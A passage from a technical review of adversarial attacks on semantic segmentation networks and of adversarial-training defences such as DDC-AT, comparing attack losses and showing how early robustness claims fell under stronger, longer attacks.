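| PSPNet, VOC | 83.3 / 81.8 | 53.4 / 53.7 | 14.9 / 20.7 |
| UPerNet with small backbone, VOC | 89.2 / 88.7 | 74.0 / 73.9 | 31.5 / 38.6 |
| UPerNet with larger backbone, VOC | 89.7 / 89.3 | 73.6 / 74.3 | 31.2 / 39.0 |
| UPerNet with small backbone, ADE20K | 56.8 / 55.9 | 28.5 / 28.5 | 3.7 / 5.2 |
| UPerNet with larger backbone, ADE20K | 58.6 / 57.6 | 31.3 / 30.9 | 4.6 / 6.2 |
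| Segmenter, ADE20K | 56.9 / 55.6 | 36.2 / 34.2 | 10.5 / 11.2 |

Jensen-Shannon is stronger on all six networks at 4/255, by at most 1.5 points, and masked cross-entropy is stronger on all six at 12/255, by up to 7.8 points. At 8/255 neither loss is consistently stronger. When Croce and colleagues repeated the attacks on the small VOC UPerNet with three random seeds, the results varied by only a few tenths of a point, so random variation does not explain the large gaps at 12/255.

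The pattern fits the conjecture but does not test its mechanism, which would require counting how many flipped pixels revert under each loss. The share of pixels already lost does not determine which loss is stronger either. At 8/255 the Segmenter has lost about half its correct pixels, and Jensen-Shannon is still 2.0 points stronger. A normally trained UPerNet on VOC loses less than a quarter of its correct pixels at 0.25/255, yet masked cross-entropy is 1.2 points stronger. An evaluator therefore cannot choose the loss from the radius or the remaining accuracy alone.

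### Searching for the smallest perturbation

The attacks so far fix the radius and try to make as many pixels wrong as possible. Rony and colleagues reverse the problem. Their attack, ALMAProx, fixes the share of wrong pixels at 99% and searches for the smallest radius that achieves it. For each pixel i it computes a rescaled margin

$$d_i = \frac{z_{y} - \max_{k \ne y} z_{k}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

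where z_y is the true class's score, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores at that pixel. The margin is positive if the pixel is correct and negative if it is wrong. Scores of 5 for the true class and 3 and 1 for the next two give a margin of 0.5. If the attack swaps the leading two scores, the margin becomes −0.5. Doubling all the scores leaves it unchanged, so a network cannot look more robust merely because its scores are larger.

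ALMAProx gives every pixel its own penalty and its own multiplier. After each step, the multiplier rises if the pixel is still correct and falls if it is wrong, so the pixel's weight depends on its history as well as its current prediction. Wrong pixels still have weight. With the starting settings and equal multipliers, a pixel with a margin of −0.5 has 44% of the weight of one exactly on the boundary, and a pixel at −1 has 25%. An overall scaling factor grows by about 2% per step, up to a cap of 1, while fewer than 99% of the pixels are wrong, and shrinks by about 2% when the attack reaches that target.

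ALMAProx also has a mask, but it works the opposite way to masked cross-entropy. It drops the pixels with the largest margins, which are the hardest to flip. The share of pixels dropped rises gradually from zero to 1% by the last step. The attack can ignore these pixels because it needs to flip only 99% to succeed. Without the mask, their multipliers would keep growing, and the attack might enlarge the whole perturbation to flip them.

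In each of the 500 steps, the attacker first changes the image to reduce the penalties, using step sizes that adapt to each colour value. A proximal step then shrinks the perturbation by replacing it with one that stays close to it, has a small maximum and leaves a valid image. In effect, this lowers a common ceiling β and cuts every larger change back to it.

Suppose there are only three colour changes, of 3, 1 and −0.5 units, and each unit of the ceiling β adds 1 to the penalty. Cutting the largest change to β adds ½(3 − β)², so the total penalty is ½(3 − β)² + β, which is lowest at β = 2. The largest change becomes 2 and the others stay as they are. For a real image, a numerical search of at most 29 rounds finds the best β. Most of the attack's running time goes to its 500 passes through the network, which took about 24 hours for the Cityscapes validation set with the largest network that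 Rony and colleagues tested.

The method works very well on normally trained networks, with a median radius of 0.32/255 for DeepLabV3+ on VOC and 0.33/255 for SegFormer, a transformer-based network, on Cityscapes. The averages were 0.34/255 and 0.33/255, so few images required a much larger radius.

ALMAProx does much worse on robust networks. Croce and colleagues compared it with APGD on masked cross-entropy, using 160 VOC images and ALMAProx's own success criterion, 99% of pixels misclassified. The two attacks performed similarly on a normally trained UPerNet. On an adversarially trained one, APGD met the criterion for every image with perturbations of at most 32/255, while ALMAProx still failed on 77% of the images, even though it ran for 500 steps and APGD for 300.

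Halmosi and colleagues adapted ALMAProx to a fixed radius of 8/255 by clipping its final perturbation. They tested it on a DeepLabv3 they had trained on Cityscapes using only PGD-attacked images, computing mIoU for each image and then averaging. The clipped attack lowered this score from 33.4% to 30.9%, while the Jensen-Shannon attack lowered it to 17.2%. Clipping puts ALMAProx at a disadvantage because the attack doesn't maximize damage within the radius. If it can make the network misclassify 99% of pixels only with a perturbation well outside the radius, clipping that perturbation may destroy its effect.

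### Changing the optimizer

Halmosi and colleagues also built two attacks that use Adam, a common optimizer for training networks. PGD moves every colour value with a nonzero gradient by the same amount at each step, whereas Adam scales each value's movement according to the recent size of its gradient. The attacks, called PAdam ("projected Adam"), use a variant of Adam called AMSGrad, which prevents these scaled steps from growing again when the gradients shrink. Both attacks take 200 steps with a nominal size of 2/255 and bring the perturbation back within the permitted radius after each step.

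PAdam-CE uses ordinary cross-entropy, so it does not reduce the influence of misclassified pixels. PAdam-Cos minimizes the cosine similarity between the correct labels and the network's raw scores. CosPGD also uses a cosine similarity, but only to weight the cross-entropy. In the numerator of the PAdam-Cos loss, every pixel's true-class score has the same coefficient, whether or not the pixel is classified correctly and however certain the network is. The final weights are not exactly equal, because the denominator, the overall size of the scores, also changes during the attack.

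On a normally trained DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes, PAdam-Cos reduced image-wise mIoU to 0.00%, while every other attack that Halmosi and colleagues tried left at least 0.67%. On a DeepLabv3 trained only on SegPGD examples, PAdam-CE lowered the score from 32.7% to 23.1%. Surprisingly, this beat Jensen-Shannon (25.1%) and masked cross-entropy (26.2%), even though those attacks took 300 steps. On the network trained on PGD examples, PAdam-CE was the weakest of the three, leaving 20.7%, compared with 17.2% for Jensen-Shannon and 18.1% for masked cross-entropy. Attacks can therefore be strengthened by means other than reweighting the pixels, and a better optimizer can sometimes make up for an unhelpful loss.

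### The weights side by side

The table gives the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the true-class score for three pixels. The true class has a probability of 0.9 at the correct pixel, 0.48 at the barely wrong one and 0.01 at the very wrong one, and a single other class has the rest. The values for CosPGD use softmax and treat the similarity as a constant within each step. Values are comparable only within a row, and the last column gives the ratio of the very wrong pixel's value to the correct pixel's. The table omits ALMAProx and PAdam-Cos because their weights do not depend on these probabilities alone.

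| Loss | Correct | Barely wrong | Very wrong | Very wrong ÷ correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PGD, PAdam-CE) | 0.100 | 0.520 | 0.990 | 9.9 |
| SegPGD, first of ten steps | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, last of ten steps | 0.055 | 0.234 | 0.446 | 8.1 |
| CosPGD | 0.099 | 0.353 | 0.010 | 0.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.034 | 0.141 | 0.023 | 0.7 |

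## How were segmentation networks first trained against attacks?

Before 2020, researchers mostly tried to protect segmentation networks without training them on attacked images. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, ran an early broad test of undefended networks on VOC and Cityscapes. They noted that no known defence worked against every attack, even for classifiers. In their tests, rescaling or otherwise transforming an attacked image greatly reduced the networks' errors, but most of this benefit vanished when the attacker accounted for the transformation. They therefore advised testing every defence with attacks designed to defeat it.

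### Defences that did not use attacked images

One option was to detect attacked images and reject them. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, relied on the fact that a network labels each pixel partly from its surroundings. They cut two random, overlapping patches out of an image, segmented each separately and compared the labels in the overlap. The labels mostly agreed on clean images but often disagreed on attacked ones, because the perturbation lost much of its effect when the surroundings changed.

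With five or more pairs of patches, this test separated clean from attacked Cityscapes images almost perfectly, even when the attacker knew the method and optimized the perturbation for random patches as well as for the whole image. A simpler detector, which blurred the image and looked for changes in the output, failed completely in several tests of this kind. But in all these attacks, the attacker wanted a specific false map, such as a "Hello Kitty" picture or a single colour, so the results do not cover attackers who accept any wrong label. Detection also does not correct the output, so a car that recognizes an attacked image still has no usable map of the road.

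Another approach was to train the network on a second task. In *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020) added a second decoder that estimates the distance to each point in the scene. They trained it on unlabelled video, using the estimated distances and camera motion to reconstruct one frame from its neighbours and the reconstruction error as the loss. They discarded this decoder after training, so the finished network was no larger than one trained on segmentation alone, but it was more robust to noise and attacks.

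Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, gave a theoretical reason why training a network on several tasks could make it more robust. An attacker targeting M tasks at once follows the average of their gradients. If these gradients are independent, equally large on average and centred on zero, they partly cancel, and the typical size of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. Real tasks are correlated, so the benefit is smaller. The measured benefit was also small when the attacker targeted only the segmentation. On Cityscapes, adding a task raised mIoU under 100-step PGD at a radius of 4/255 from 10.2% to 11.2%.

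Mao and colleagues also trained the same architecture on attacked images, which helped much more. Under Houdini, a 100-step attack that directly targets mIoU, mIoU rose from 5.0% to 17.1%, while mIoU on clean images fell from 48.6% to 42.0%. Adding depth estimation to the adversarial training raised mIoU under Houdini to 19.5%.

A third group of defences used several networks at once. In *On the Robustness of Redundant Teacher-Student Frameworks for Semantic Segmentation*, Bar, Huger and colleagues (2019) combined a fixed teacher network, a fixed student and a second student that keeps adapting while in use. They hoped an attacker would struggle to target a constantly changing network. On Cityscapes, the ratio of attacked to clean mIoU rose from about 35% to about 80%. However, the attacks were generated using the fixed student, so this result is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker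 who knows the adapting student's current weights. A follow-up, *Robust Semantic Segmentation by Redundant Networks with a Layer-Specific Loss Contribution* (2020), added majority voting among the three networks to detect and correct errors.

Many researchers expected little from adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues called it "hard to adapt for the segmentation task" but gave no reason. Mao and colleagues pointed out that generating the attacks makes training several times slower. As late as 2021, Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues described its effect as "still marginal" in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, and considered it unclear which attacked images a network needs, or how many. The studies they cited for this were about classifiers.

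### Training on half clean, half attacked images

*Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) set out to study adversarial training for segmentation systematically. Its baseline, which it calls standard adversarial training, uses mixed batches of clean and attacked images. Each update attacks every image in a batch, then trains the network with ordinary cross-entropy on the clean versions of the first half and the attacked versions of the second half.

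They chose this mixture because they found that adversarial training makes it harder for the network to learn clean images, and they wanted good results on both clean and adversarial inputs. Earlier work had also used mixed batches to scale adversarial training to large classifiers. Other researchers later tested whether including the clean half reduces robustness.

The training attack is the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. Xu and colleagues set the radius to 0.03, or 7.65 units on the 0–255 scale, just under the usual 8/255. The attack takes three steps of 0.01, or 2.55 units, so a colour value reaches the edge of the permitted range only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If the sign changes once, the value ends up 2.55 units from where it started. The training images therefore cover the permitted range less fully than the radius suggests.

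### Sorting pixels by their response to an attack

Xu and colleagues then tried to improve on this baseline with dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT). They observed that an attack usually changes the network's labels for only some pixels. A clean pixel has the "boundary property" if the attack changes its label. Such pixels probably lie close to the boundary between two classes in the network's output. They argue that the clean and attacked versions of these pixels differ too much for one branch of the network to learn both easily.

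The definition uses the network's predictions before and after the attack, but not the correct label. If the network labels a cow "horse" both times, the cow's pixels therefore lack the boundary property, even though all of them are misclassified.

During training, the network has one shared backbone and three branches:

- The main branch assigns classes. It should learn from all attacked pixels and from clean pixels without the boundary property.
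- The auxiliary branch also assigns classes. It should learn from clean pixels with the boundary property.
- The mask branch predicts which of the other two should handle each pixel. Its output p is 1 for the auxiliary branch and 0 for the main branch.

The combined prediction at a pixel comes from whichever branch the mask branch selects. To train the mask branch, Xu and colleagues compute a correct answer for it, the mask label M, as follows:

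1. Run all three branches on the clean image and record the combined label of each pixel.
2. Attack the image, using the loss of the main branch alone.
3. Run all three branches on the attacked image and record the combined labels again.
4. For the clean image, set M to 1 wherever the two labels differ and to 0 elsewhere.
5. For the attacked image, set M to 0 everywhere, since all its pixels belong in the main branch.

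This needs no extra annotation, but it requires an attack on every image, including those that enter the batch clean. Mixed-batch training needs attacks for only half the images.

The three losses, with a running over the pixels and N as their number, are

$$L_{main} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_a (1-p_a)\, L_{CE}\big(f_{main}(x)_a, y_a\big)$$

$$L_{aux} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_a p_a\, L_{CE}\big(f_{aux}(x)_a, y_a\big)$$

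$$L_{mask} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_a L_{CE}\big(f_{mask}(x)_a, M_a\big)$$

All three losses have equal weight. The first two train the class-assigning branches and the backbone, and the third trains the mask branch and the backbone. The class losses use the mask branch's prediction p rather than the mask label M. As a result, some pixels, possibly including attacked ones, go to the wrong branch early in training, when the mask branch still makes many mistakes.

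### One pixel on the edge of a horse

In an example with invented probabilities, a clean pixel lies on the outline of a horse. Early in training, the main branch gives it 55% for "horse" and 45% for "background". The mask branch gives 20% to the auxiliary branch, so p is 0 and the combined label is "horse". After the three-step attack, the main branch gives 30% to "horse" and 70% to "background". The label has changed, so M is 1.

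The mask branch's prediction for this pixel was wrong, so its loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. But p is still 0 for this update, so the main branch, not the auxiliary branch, trains on the pixel, with a loss of −log 0.55, or 0.60.

After some updates, the mask branch learns to recognize such outlines and sets p to 1 for the clean pixel. The auxiliary branch now learns to label the clean pixel, while the main branch stops training on it but keeps learning from attacked images. All the branches improve the backbone they share. Eventually the main branch gives "horse" 60% even after an attack. The clean and attacked labels agree again, M becomes 0, and the mask branch learns to send the pixel back to the main branch.

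Xu and colleagues say that pixels return because they become robust in the auxiliary branch, but their algorithm suggests a somewhat different explanation. Once the mask branch works as intended, it sends every attacked pixel to the main branch, so the algorithm compares the auxiliary branch's label for the clean pixel with the main branch's label for the attacked one. The pixel therefore returns when the main branch withstands the attack, whether or not the auxiliary branch would.

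Xu and colleagues tracked the share of clean pixels with the boundary property over about 50 passes through VOC and 400 through Cityscapes. On both datasets it fell almost to zero, as did the share that the mask branch sent to the auxiliary branch. The combined prediction was then nearly identical to the main branch's, so they discarded the other two branches. The finished network is as small and fast as an ordinary one, and only its training takes more computation.

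### Results against the training attack and longer versions of it

Xu and colleagues trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 on VOC and Cityscapes and attacked them with the same radius and step size as in training. The table gives mIoU in percent. For the two defences, each figure is the average of two training runs.

| Network and dataset | Training | Clean | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
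| PSPNet, VOC | Normal | 76.9 | 18.9 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| | Mixed-batch | 74.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 | 27.9 |
| | DDC-AT | 76.0 | 75.6 | 47.9 | 33.8 |
| DeepLabv3, VOC | Normal | 77.5 | 19.6 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| | Mixed-batch | 72.7 | 62.4 | 43.1 | 28.8 |
| | DDC-AT | 75.2 | 69.9 | 43.6 | 32.3 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | Normal | 74.6 | 26.2 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| | Mixed-batch | 69.0 | 46.7 | 32.9 | 25.8 |
| | DDC-AT | 71.7 | 50.2 | 34.7 | 28.7 |
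| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | Normal | 74.8 | 26.0 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| | Mixed-batch | 69.4 | 46.1 | 31.8 | 26.2 |
| | DDC-AT | 71.3 | 50.9 | 34.9 | 29.0 |

In all four cases, mixed-batch training lowers clean mIoU by 2.6 to 5.6 points and raises the score under the six-step attack by more than 20 points. Compared with mixed-batch training, DDC-AT raises clean mIoU by 1.7 to 2.7 points and that score by another 2.8 to 5.9 points.

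The two-step results overstate how robust the defences are. Without a random start, two steps can change a colour value by at most 5.1 units, so the attack reaches only two-thirds of the stated radius. The PSPNet trained with DDC-AT on VOC loses almost nothing under two steps, but it loses 28 points when the attack takes four steps, one more than in training, and another 14 points at six. This steep fall just beyond the training attack resembles what Mądry and colleagues saw in classifiers that overfitted to a single-step attack.

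Xu and colleagues considered six attack steps enough because using 10 or 20 changed the average mIoU by no more than 2.5 points. This shows that BIM with this loss and step size gains little from more steps in that range. But an attack can stall while many pixels remain vulnerable, as happens with plain cross-entropy on segmentation networks.

They also used three other attacks. DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, the Carlini-Wagner attack balances the size of the perturbation against its success, and a version of BIM limits the perturbation's overall length instead of its largest value. DDC-AT scored higher on average than mixed-batch training under each attack, on both datasets and with both networks. But the VOC PSPNet trained with DDC-AT scored 61.2%, 67.4% and 37.1% under these attacks, all above its 33.8% under six steps of ordinary BIM. These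 higher scores add little evidence of robustness, because a network's robustness is judged by its worst result.

On Cityscapes, Xu and colleagues compared DDC-AT with the earlier multi-task and teacher-student defences. Under two-step BIM, PSPNet reached 50.2% with DDC-AT, 47.9% with the 2020 teacher-student method and 41.6% with the 2019 one. It reached 38.4% with Klingner and colleagues' multi-task method and 30.3% with Mao and colleagues'. The mixed-batch baseline reached 46.7%, less than the 2020 teacher-student method, so adversarial training had no clear lead on this weak attack. The comparison did not include four-step or six-step attacks.

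### Attacks borrowed from another network

In a black-box test, the attacker cannot use the gradients of the target network. Xu and colleagues attacked PSPNet with images computed on an adversarially trained DeepLabv3, and vice versa. The table compares these black-box attacks with white-box attacks that use the same number of steps. Each cell gives the white-box mIoU first and the black-box mIoU second.

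| Network and dataset | Training | 2 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, VOC | Mixed-batch | 68.1 / 56.5 | 27.9 / 44.9 |
| | DDC-AT | 75.6 / 61.5 | 33.8 / 46.1 |
| DeepLabv3, VOC | Mixed-batch | 62.4 / 51.8 | 28.8 / 45.0 |
| | DDC-AT | 69.9 / 60.4 | 32.3 / 46.0 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | Mixed-batch | 46.7 / 44.4 | 25.8 / 30.8 |
| | DDC-AT | 50.2 / 50.6 | 28.7 / 32.3 |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | Mixed-batch | 46.1 / 43.2 | 26.2 / 31.6 |
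| | DDC-AT | 50.9 / 47.8 | 29.0 / 32.8 |

Xu and colleagues present these results as further support for DDC-AT, which scores higher than mixed-batch training in every black-box comparison. They do not discuss that, in seven of the eight rows of the two-step column, the black-box attack with borrowed images does more damage than the white-box attack. A white-box attacker could use the same images, so the best white-box attack is always at least as strong. The white-box tests in those rows therefore overestimate robustness, by at least 14 points of mIoU for DDC-AT on the VOC PSPNet.

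A likely explanation is gradient masking, in which training makes a network's gradients near clean images less useful to an attacker without removing the harmful perturbations. The normal order returns at six steps, so longer attacks overcome at least part of the masking, though the result does not measure how much remains.

Xu and colleagues' black-box results also conflict with those of Xiao and colleagues, who found that attacks barely transfer between segmentation networks, even when the networks differ only in their random starting weights. A six-step attack computed on another network cut a normally trained PSPNet on VOC to 6.0%, almost as low as the 5.4% under the white-box attack. The attacks' different goals probably explain much of the conflict. Xiao and colleagues counted a transfer as successful only if the second network produced the intended false map, while Xu and colleagues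 counted any wrong label.

### Does the sorting rule matter?

Xu and colleagues also tested, on VOC, two other ways of dividing the pixels between the main and auxiliary branches. In DDC-AT-M, the auxiliary branch handles both clean and attacked pixels with the boundary property. In DDC-AT-N, it handles only the attacked ones, and all clean pixels go to the main branch. The table gives mIoU in percent.

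| Network | Test | Mixed-batch | DDC-AT-M | DDC-AT-N | DDC-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | Clean | 74.3 | 75.1 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| | 2 steps | 68.1 | 69.0 | 73.7 | 75.6 |
| | 4 steps | 44.5 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 47.9 |
| | 6 steps | 27.9 | 30.4 | 31.8 | 33.8 |
| DeepLabv3 | Clean | 72.7 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| | 2 steps | 62.4 | 72.0 | 68.3 | 69.9 |
| | 4 steps | 43.1 | 45.1 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| | 6 steps | 28.8 | 31.4 | 31.2 | 32.3 |

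On PSPNet, DDC-AT's original rule for assigning pixels to branches is best in every test. Xu and colleagues write that both alternative rules score lower than DDC-AT on DeepLabv3, but DDC-AT-M scores higher there against two- and four-step attacks. Its results also vary more, with standard deviations of up to 4.7 points. All three rules beat mixed-batch training on clean images and against six-step attacks, including DDC-AT-N, which sends the opposite kind of pixel to the auxiliary branch. Much of the gain may therefore come from having extra branches during training, regardless of which pixels they handle.

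### What a reader could conclude in 2021

A simple recipe with three attack steps worked on two architectures and two datasets, and performance on clean images fell only moderately. These results are good reason to reject the view that adversarial training does not suit segmentation. DDC-AT's advantage on clean images was credible, because the gap between the averages was larger than the sum of the two standard deviations in all four cases.

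DDC-AT's robustness advantage over mixed-batch training was less certain. On Cityscapes it was about three points at six steps, more than the combined standard deviations. On VOC, the gain for PSPNet was larger, but the results also varied more. Mixed-batch training scored 27.9% ± 3.2 and DDC-AT scored 33.8% ± 4.0, from only two runs each. At four steps, the two methods' ranges overlapped for both networks on VOC.

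The absolute scores, 26% to 34%, were the least reliable results. They were measured under short attacks, so they are only upper bounds on what the networks would score against a stronger attacker. Xie and colleagues had published an attack in 2017 that ignores pixels the network already gets wrong, and Mao and colleagues were using 100-step attacks in 2020. Xu and colleagues reported neither kind of test, although the two-step black-box results gave a specific reason to run them. Other researchers later ran such tests on the same networks.

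## Did the first robustness claims survive stronger attacks?

Xu and colleagues published their trained weights, so other researchers could attack the same networks that produced the reported scores. Four groups did so between 2022 and 2024. Under their attacks, the mIoU of the DDC-AT PSPNet on VOC at 8/255 fell from the published 33.8% to 10.5%, and then to zero.

### More steps

In 2022, Gu and colleagues attacked the released DDC-AT networks using PGD with the same radius and step size as Xu and colleagues, but for up to 100 steps. The table gives the mIoU of PSPNet in percent. It includes SegPGD-AT networks that Gu and colleagues trained on mixed batches with three or seven attack steps.

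| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD10 | PGD20 | PGD40 | PGD100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Normal | 76.6 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| | DDC-AT | 75.9 | 28.5 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 10.5 |
| | SegPGD-AT, 3 steps | 75.4 | 26.6 | 20.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |
| | SegPGD-AT, 7 steps | 74.5 | 25.7 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 19.2 |
| Cityscapes | Normal | 74.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| | DDC-AT | 71.9 | 24.4 | 20.9 | 17.9 | 13.0 |
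| | SegPGD-AT, 3 steps | 71.0 | 33.5 | 25.2 | 19.2 | 13.0 |
| | SegPGD-AT, 7 steps | 70.2 | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 23.1 |

On VOC, DDC-AT scores higher than both SegPGD-AT networks after 10 attack steps but lower than both after 20, so an evaluation that stopped at 10 steps would have ranked them incorrectly. On Cityscapes, a nine-point gap between DDC-AT and three-step SegPGD-AT disappears as the number of attack steps increases.

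The VOC series contradicts the statement by Xu and colleagues that going from 6 steps to 10 or 20 changes mIoU by no more than 2.5 points. DDC-AT scored 33.8% at 6 steps in their test and 19.0% at 20 steps in the later one. Variation between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, is too small to explain this gap. The statement does hold for the normally trained PSPNet, which scored 5.4% at 6 steps and 4.1% at 20 in the same two tests.

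Gu and colleagues also started their attack from a random point within the radius, which Xu and colleagues had not done. This may explain some of the gap. The two-step black-box results had suggested that gradients near clean images were misleading, and a random start would help the attacker avoid them.

The black-box scores fell as well. Xu and colleagues had reported 46.0% mIoU on VOC for the DDC-AT DeepLabv3 under six-step attacks computed on another network. Gu and colleagues computed 100-step attacks on a mixed-batch PSPNet and transferred them to the same DeepLabv3. Its mIoU fell to 14.9% with PGD and 11.9% with SegPGD, close to the 11.0% under 100 steps of white-box PGD. An attacker could therefore do nearly as much damage without access to the network's gradients as with it.

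Attacks with the same name also gave different results in the two studies. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the DDC-AT PSPNet on VOC scored 67.4% in the original test and 39.7% in the later one. Under DeepFool, it scored 61.2% in the original test and 67.8% in the later one. It is therefore hard to judge an attack's strength from its name without knowing its settings.

These tests showed that the original scores of around 30% depended on short attacks. After 100 steps, DDC-AT's mIoU on VOC was still three times that of the normally trained network, so the tests did not yet show that the method was worthless. But its mIoU had fallen by almost four points between step 40 and step 100, and the attack used plain cross-entropy, which directs much of the attack at pixels that are already misclassified.

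### A smaller radius

Croce and colleagues attacked the released DDC-AT PSPNet on VOC at three radii, with 300 steps per attack. Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs three attacks with different losses and keeps the worst result. Each table cell gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU, in percent.

| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 7.1 / 3.9 | 6.5 / 3.5 | 4.5 / 3.2 |
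| SegPGD | 3.9 / 2.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 | 2.1 / 1.3 |
| SEA | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The most important result is that SEA leaves practically no correct pixels even at 2/255, about a quarter of the radius used in training.

A network is useless at an mIoU of either 2.2% or 0.1%, so Croce and colleagues overstate the difference between the attacks when they write that SegPGD "still flags robustness" at this radius. They wrote their own version of SegPGD because no code was available. They searched for good step sizes at 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated to 2/255, so a better step size might have closed part of the gap.

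The table also shows that some of the scores must be too high. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the true mIoU at 8/255 cannot exceed the 0.1% that SEA found at 2/255. Yet the mIoU measured with CosPGD at 8/255 is 3.2%.

Croce and colleagues also measured 0.0% pixel accuracy and mIoU for the simpler baseline, Xu and colleagues' mixed-batch PSPNet, at 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255. The earlier debate over whether DDC-AT was a few points more robust than this baseline therefore no longer matters, at least on VOC.

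Their direct evidence covers one architecture and one dataset. Rony and colleagues had already attacked the DDC-AT DeepLabv3 with ALMAProx. The average perturbation ALMAProx found was smaller than 1/255 for every network they tested on Cityscapes, including this one.

Croce and colleagues could not test SegPGD-AT against stronger attacks because its weights were not public. They instead quoted the 17.0% mIoU that Gu and colleagues had measured on VOC, using 100 steps of SegPGD against a PSPNet trained with seven, and warned that this score might be too high.

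### Ten attacks per image

Halmosi and colleagues ran the broadest test, covering twelve defended networks: PSPNet and DeepLabv3 on both datasets, each trained with DDC-AT, mixed-batch PGD and mixed-batch SegPGD-AT. Xu and colleagues had released the eight DDC-AT and PGD networks. Halmosi and colleagues trained the four SegPGD-AT networks themselves, using code that Gu and colleagues provided.

They ran ten attacks on every validation image at 8/255 and kept the most damaging result for each image. The table gives class-wise mIoU in percent, first on clean images and then under attack.

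| Network and dataset | Normal | DDC-AT | Mixed-batch PGD | Mixed-batch SegPGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, VOC | 68.9 / 0.00 | 67.5 / 0.00 | 66.7 / 0.06 | 51.6 / 0.02 |
| DeepLabv3, VOC | 68.8 / 0.00 | 67.3 / 0.00 | 63.2 / 0.00 | 52.5 / 0.01 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 66.3 / 0.00 | 63.9 / 0.01 | 61.9 / 0.04 | 59.7 / 0.01 |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 67.0 / 0.00 | 64.0 / 0.04 | 63.3 / 0.01 | 59.9 / 0.00 |

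All twelve networks failed completely by either measure. The highest pixel accuracy of any defended network under attack was 0.51%, and the highest image-wise mIoU was 0.12%.

Seven of the ten attacks individually left the DDC-AT DeepLabv3 for Cityscapes with an image-wise mIoU below 3%. Keeping the worst of the ten results therefore did not cause this collapse, though it lowers any score somewhat.

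Halmosi and colleagues also measured how small a successful perturbation can be. The DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT networks resisted only perturbations smaller than about 0.5/255, compared with 0.25/255 for normally trained networks. This improvement is useless because ordinary image files store colours in whole units of 1/255 and cannot represent a change of half a unit.

### Why the SegPGD-AT scores differ so much

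Gu and colleagues measured 13.0% and 23.1% mIoU for their SegPGD-AT PSPNets on Cityscapes after 100 steps of PGD. Halmosi and colleagues later measured 0.01%. The two groups tested different networks and processed the images differently, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference.

The scores on clean images help separate these last two factors. Both groups tested the same released DDC-AT networks, so their scores for DDC-AT must differ because of how they processed the images. The table gives the clean mIoU of PSPNet in percent.

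| Training and dataset | Gu and colleagues | Halmosi and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, VOC | 75.9 | 67.5 | 8.4 |
| SegPGD-AT (3 steps), VOC | 75.4 | 51.6 | 23.8 |
| DDC-AT, Cityscapes | 71.9 | 63.9 | 8.0 |
| SegPGD-AT (3 steps), Cityscapes | 71.0 | 59.7 | 11.3 |

Image processing accounts for about eight points on each dataset. If it affects SegPGD-AT equally, then after correcting for it, the retrained network is about 15 points worse than the original on VOC but only about three points worse on Cityscapes. The VOC network is a much poorer copy than the Cityscapes network, so its failure is weak evidence about the original.

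The number of attack steps in training matters too. Halmosi and colleagues used the same configuration for SegPGD-AT as for their PGD-trained networks, which implies three steps, so their score should be compared with 13.0%, not 23.1%. The seven-step networks apparently remain untested against the stronger attacks. The seven-step Cityscapes PSPNet loses only four points between PGD10 and PGD100, while the three-step one loses more than 20. The smaller drop could reflect real robustness, or PGD could be getting stuck. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the published SegPGD-AT models show no sign of robustness, but for the seven-step networks this goes beyond what they tested.

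Retraining can also change the score under a fixed attack. Gu and colleagues trained a mixed-batch PSPNet on Cityscapes with three-step PGD, and it kept only 4.0% mIoU after 100 steps of PGD. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) tested the network that Xu and colleagues had released for the same recipe and measured 14.7% after 120 steps, as reported in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*. Some of that difference may come from image processing, but a single retrained network does not reliably show how robust the original is.

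### Tiles and whole images

Xu et al. and Gu et al. cut each image into overlapping tiles, attacked the tiles and averaged the predictions where they overlapped. For clean images, they also included the prediction for a mirrored copy in the average. Halmosi et al. instead attacked whole images, after halving the width and height of those from Cityscapes. They report that they can reproduce the published values with the original techniques.

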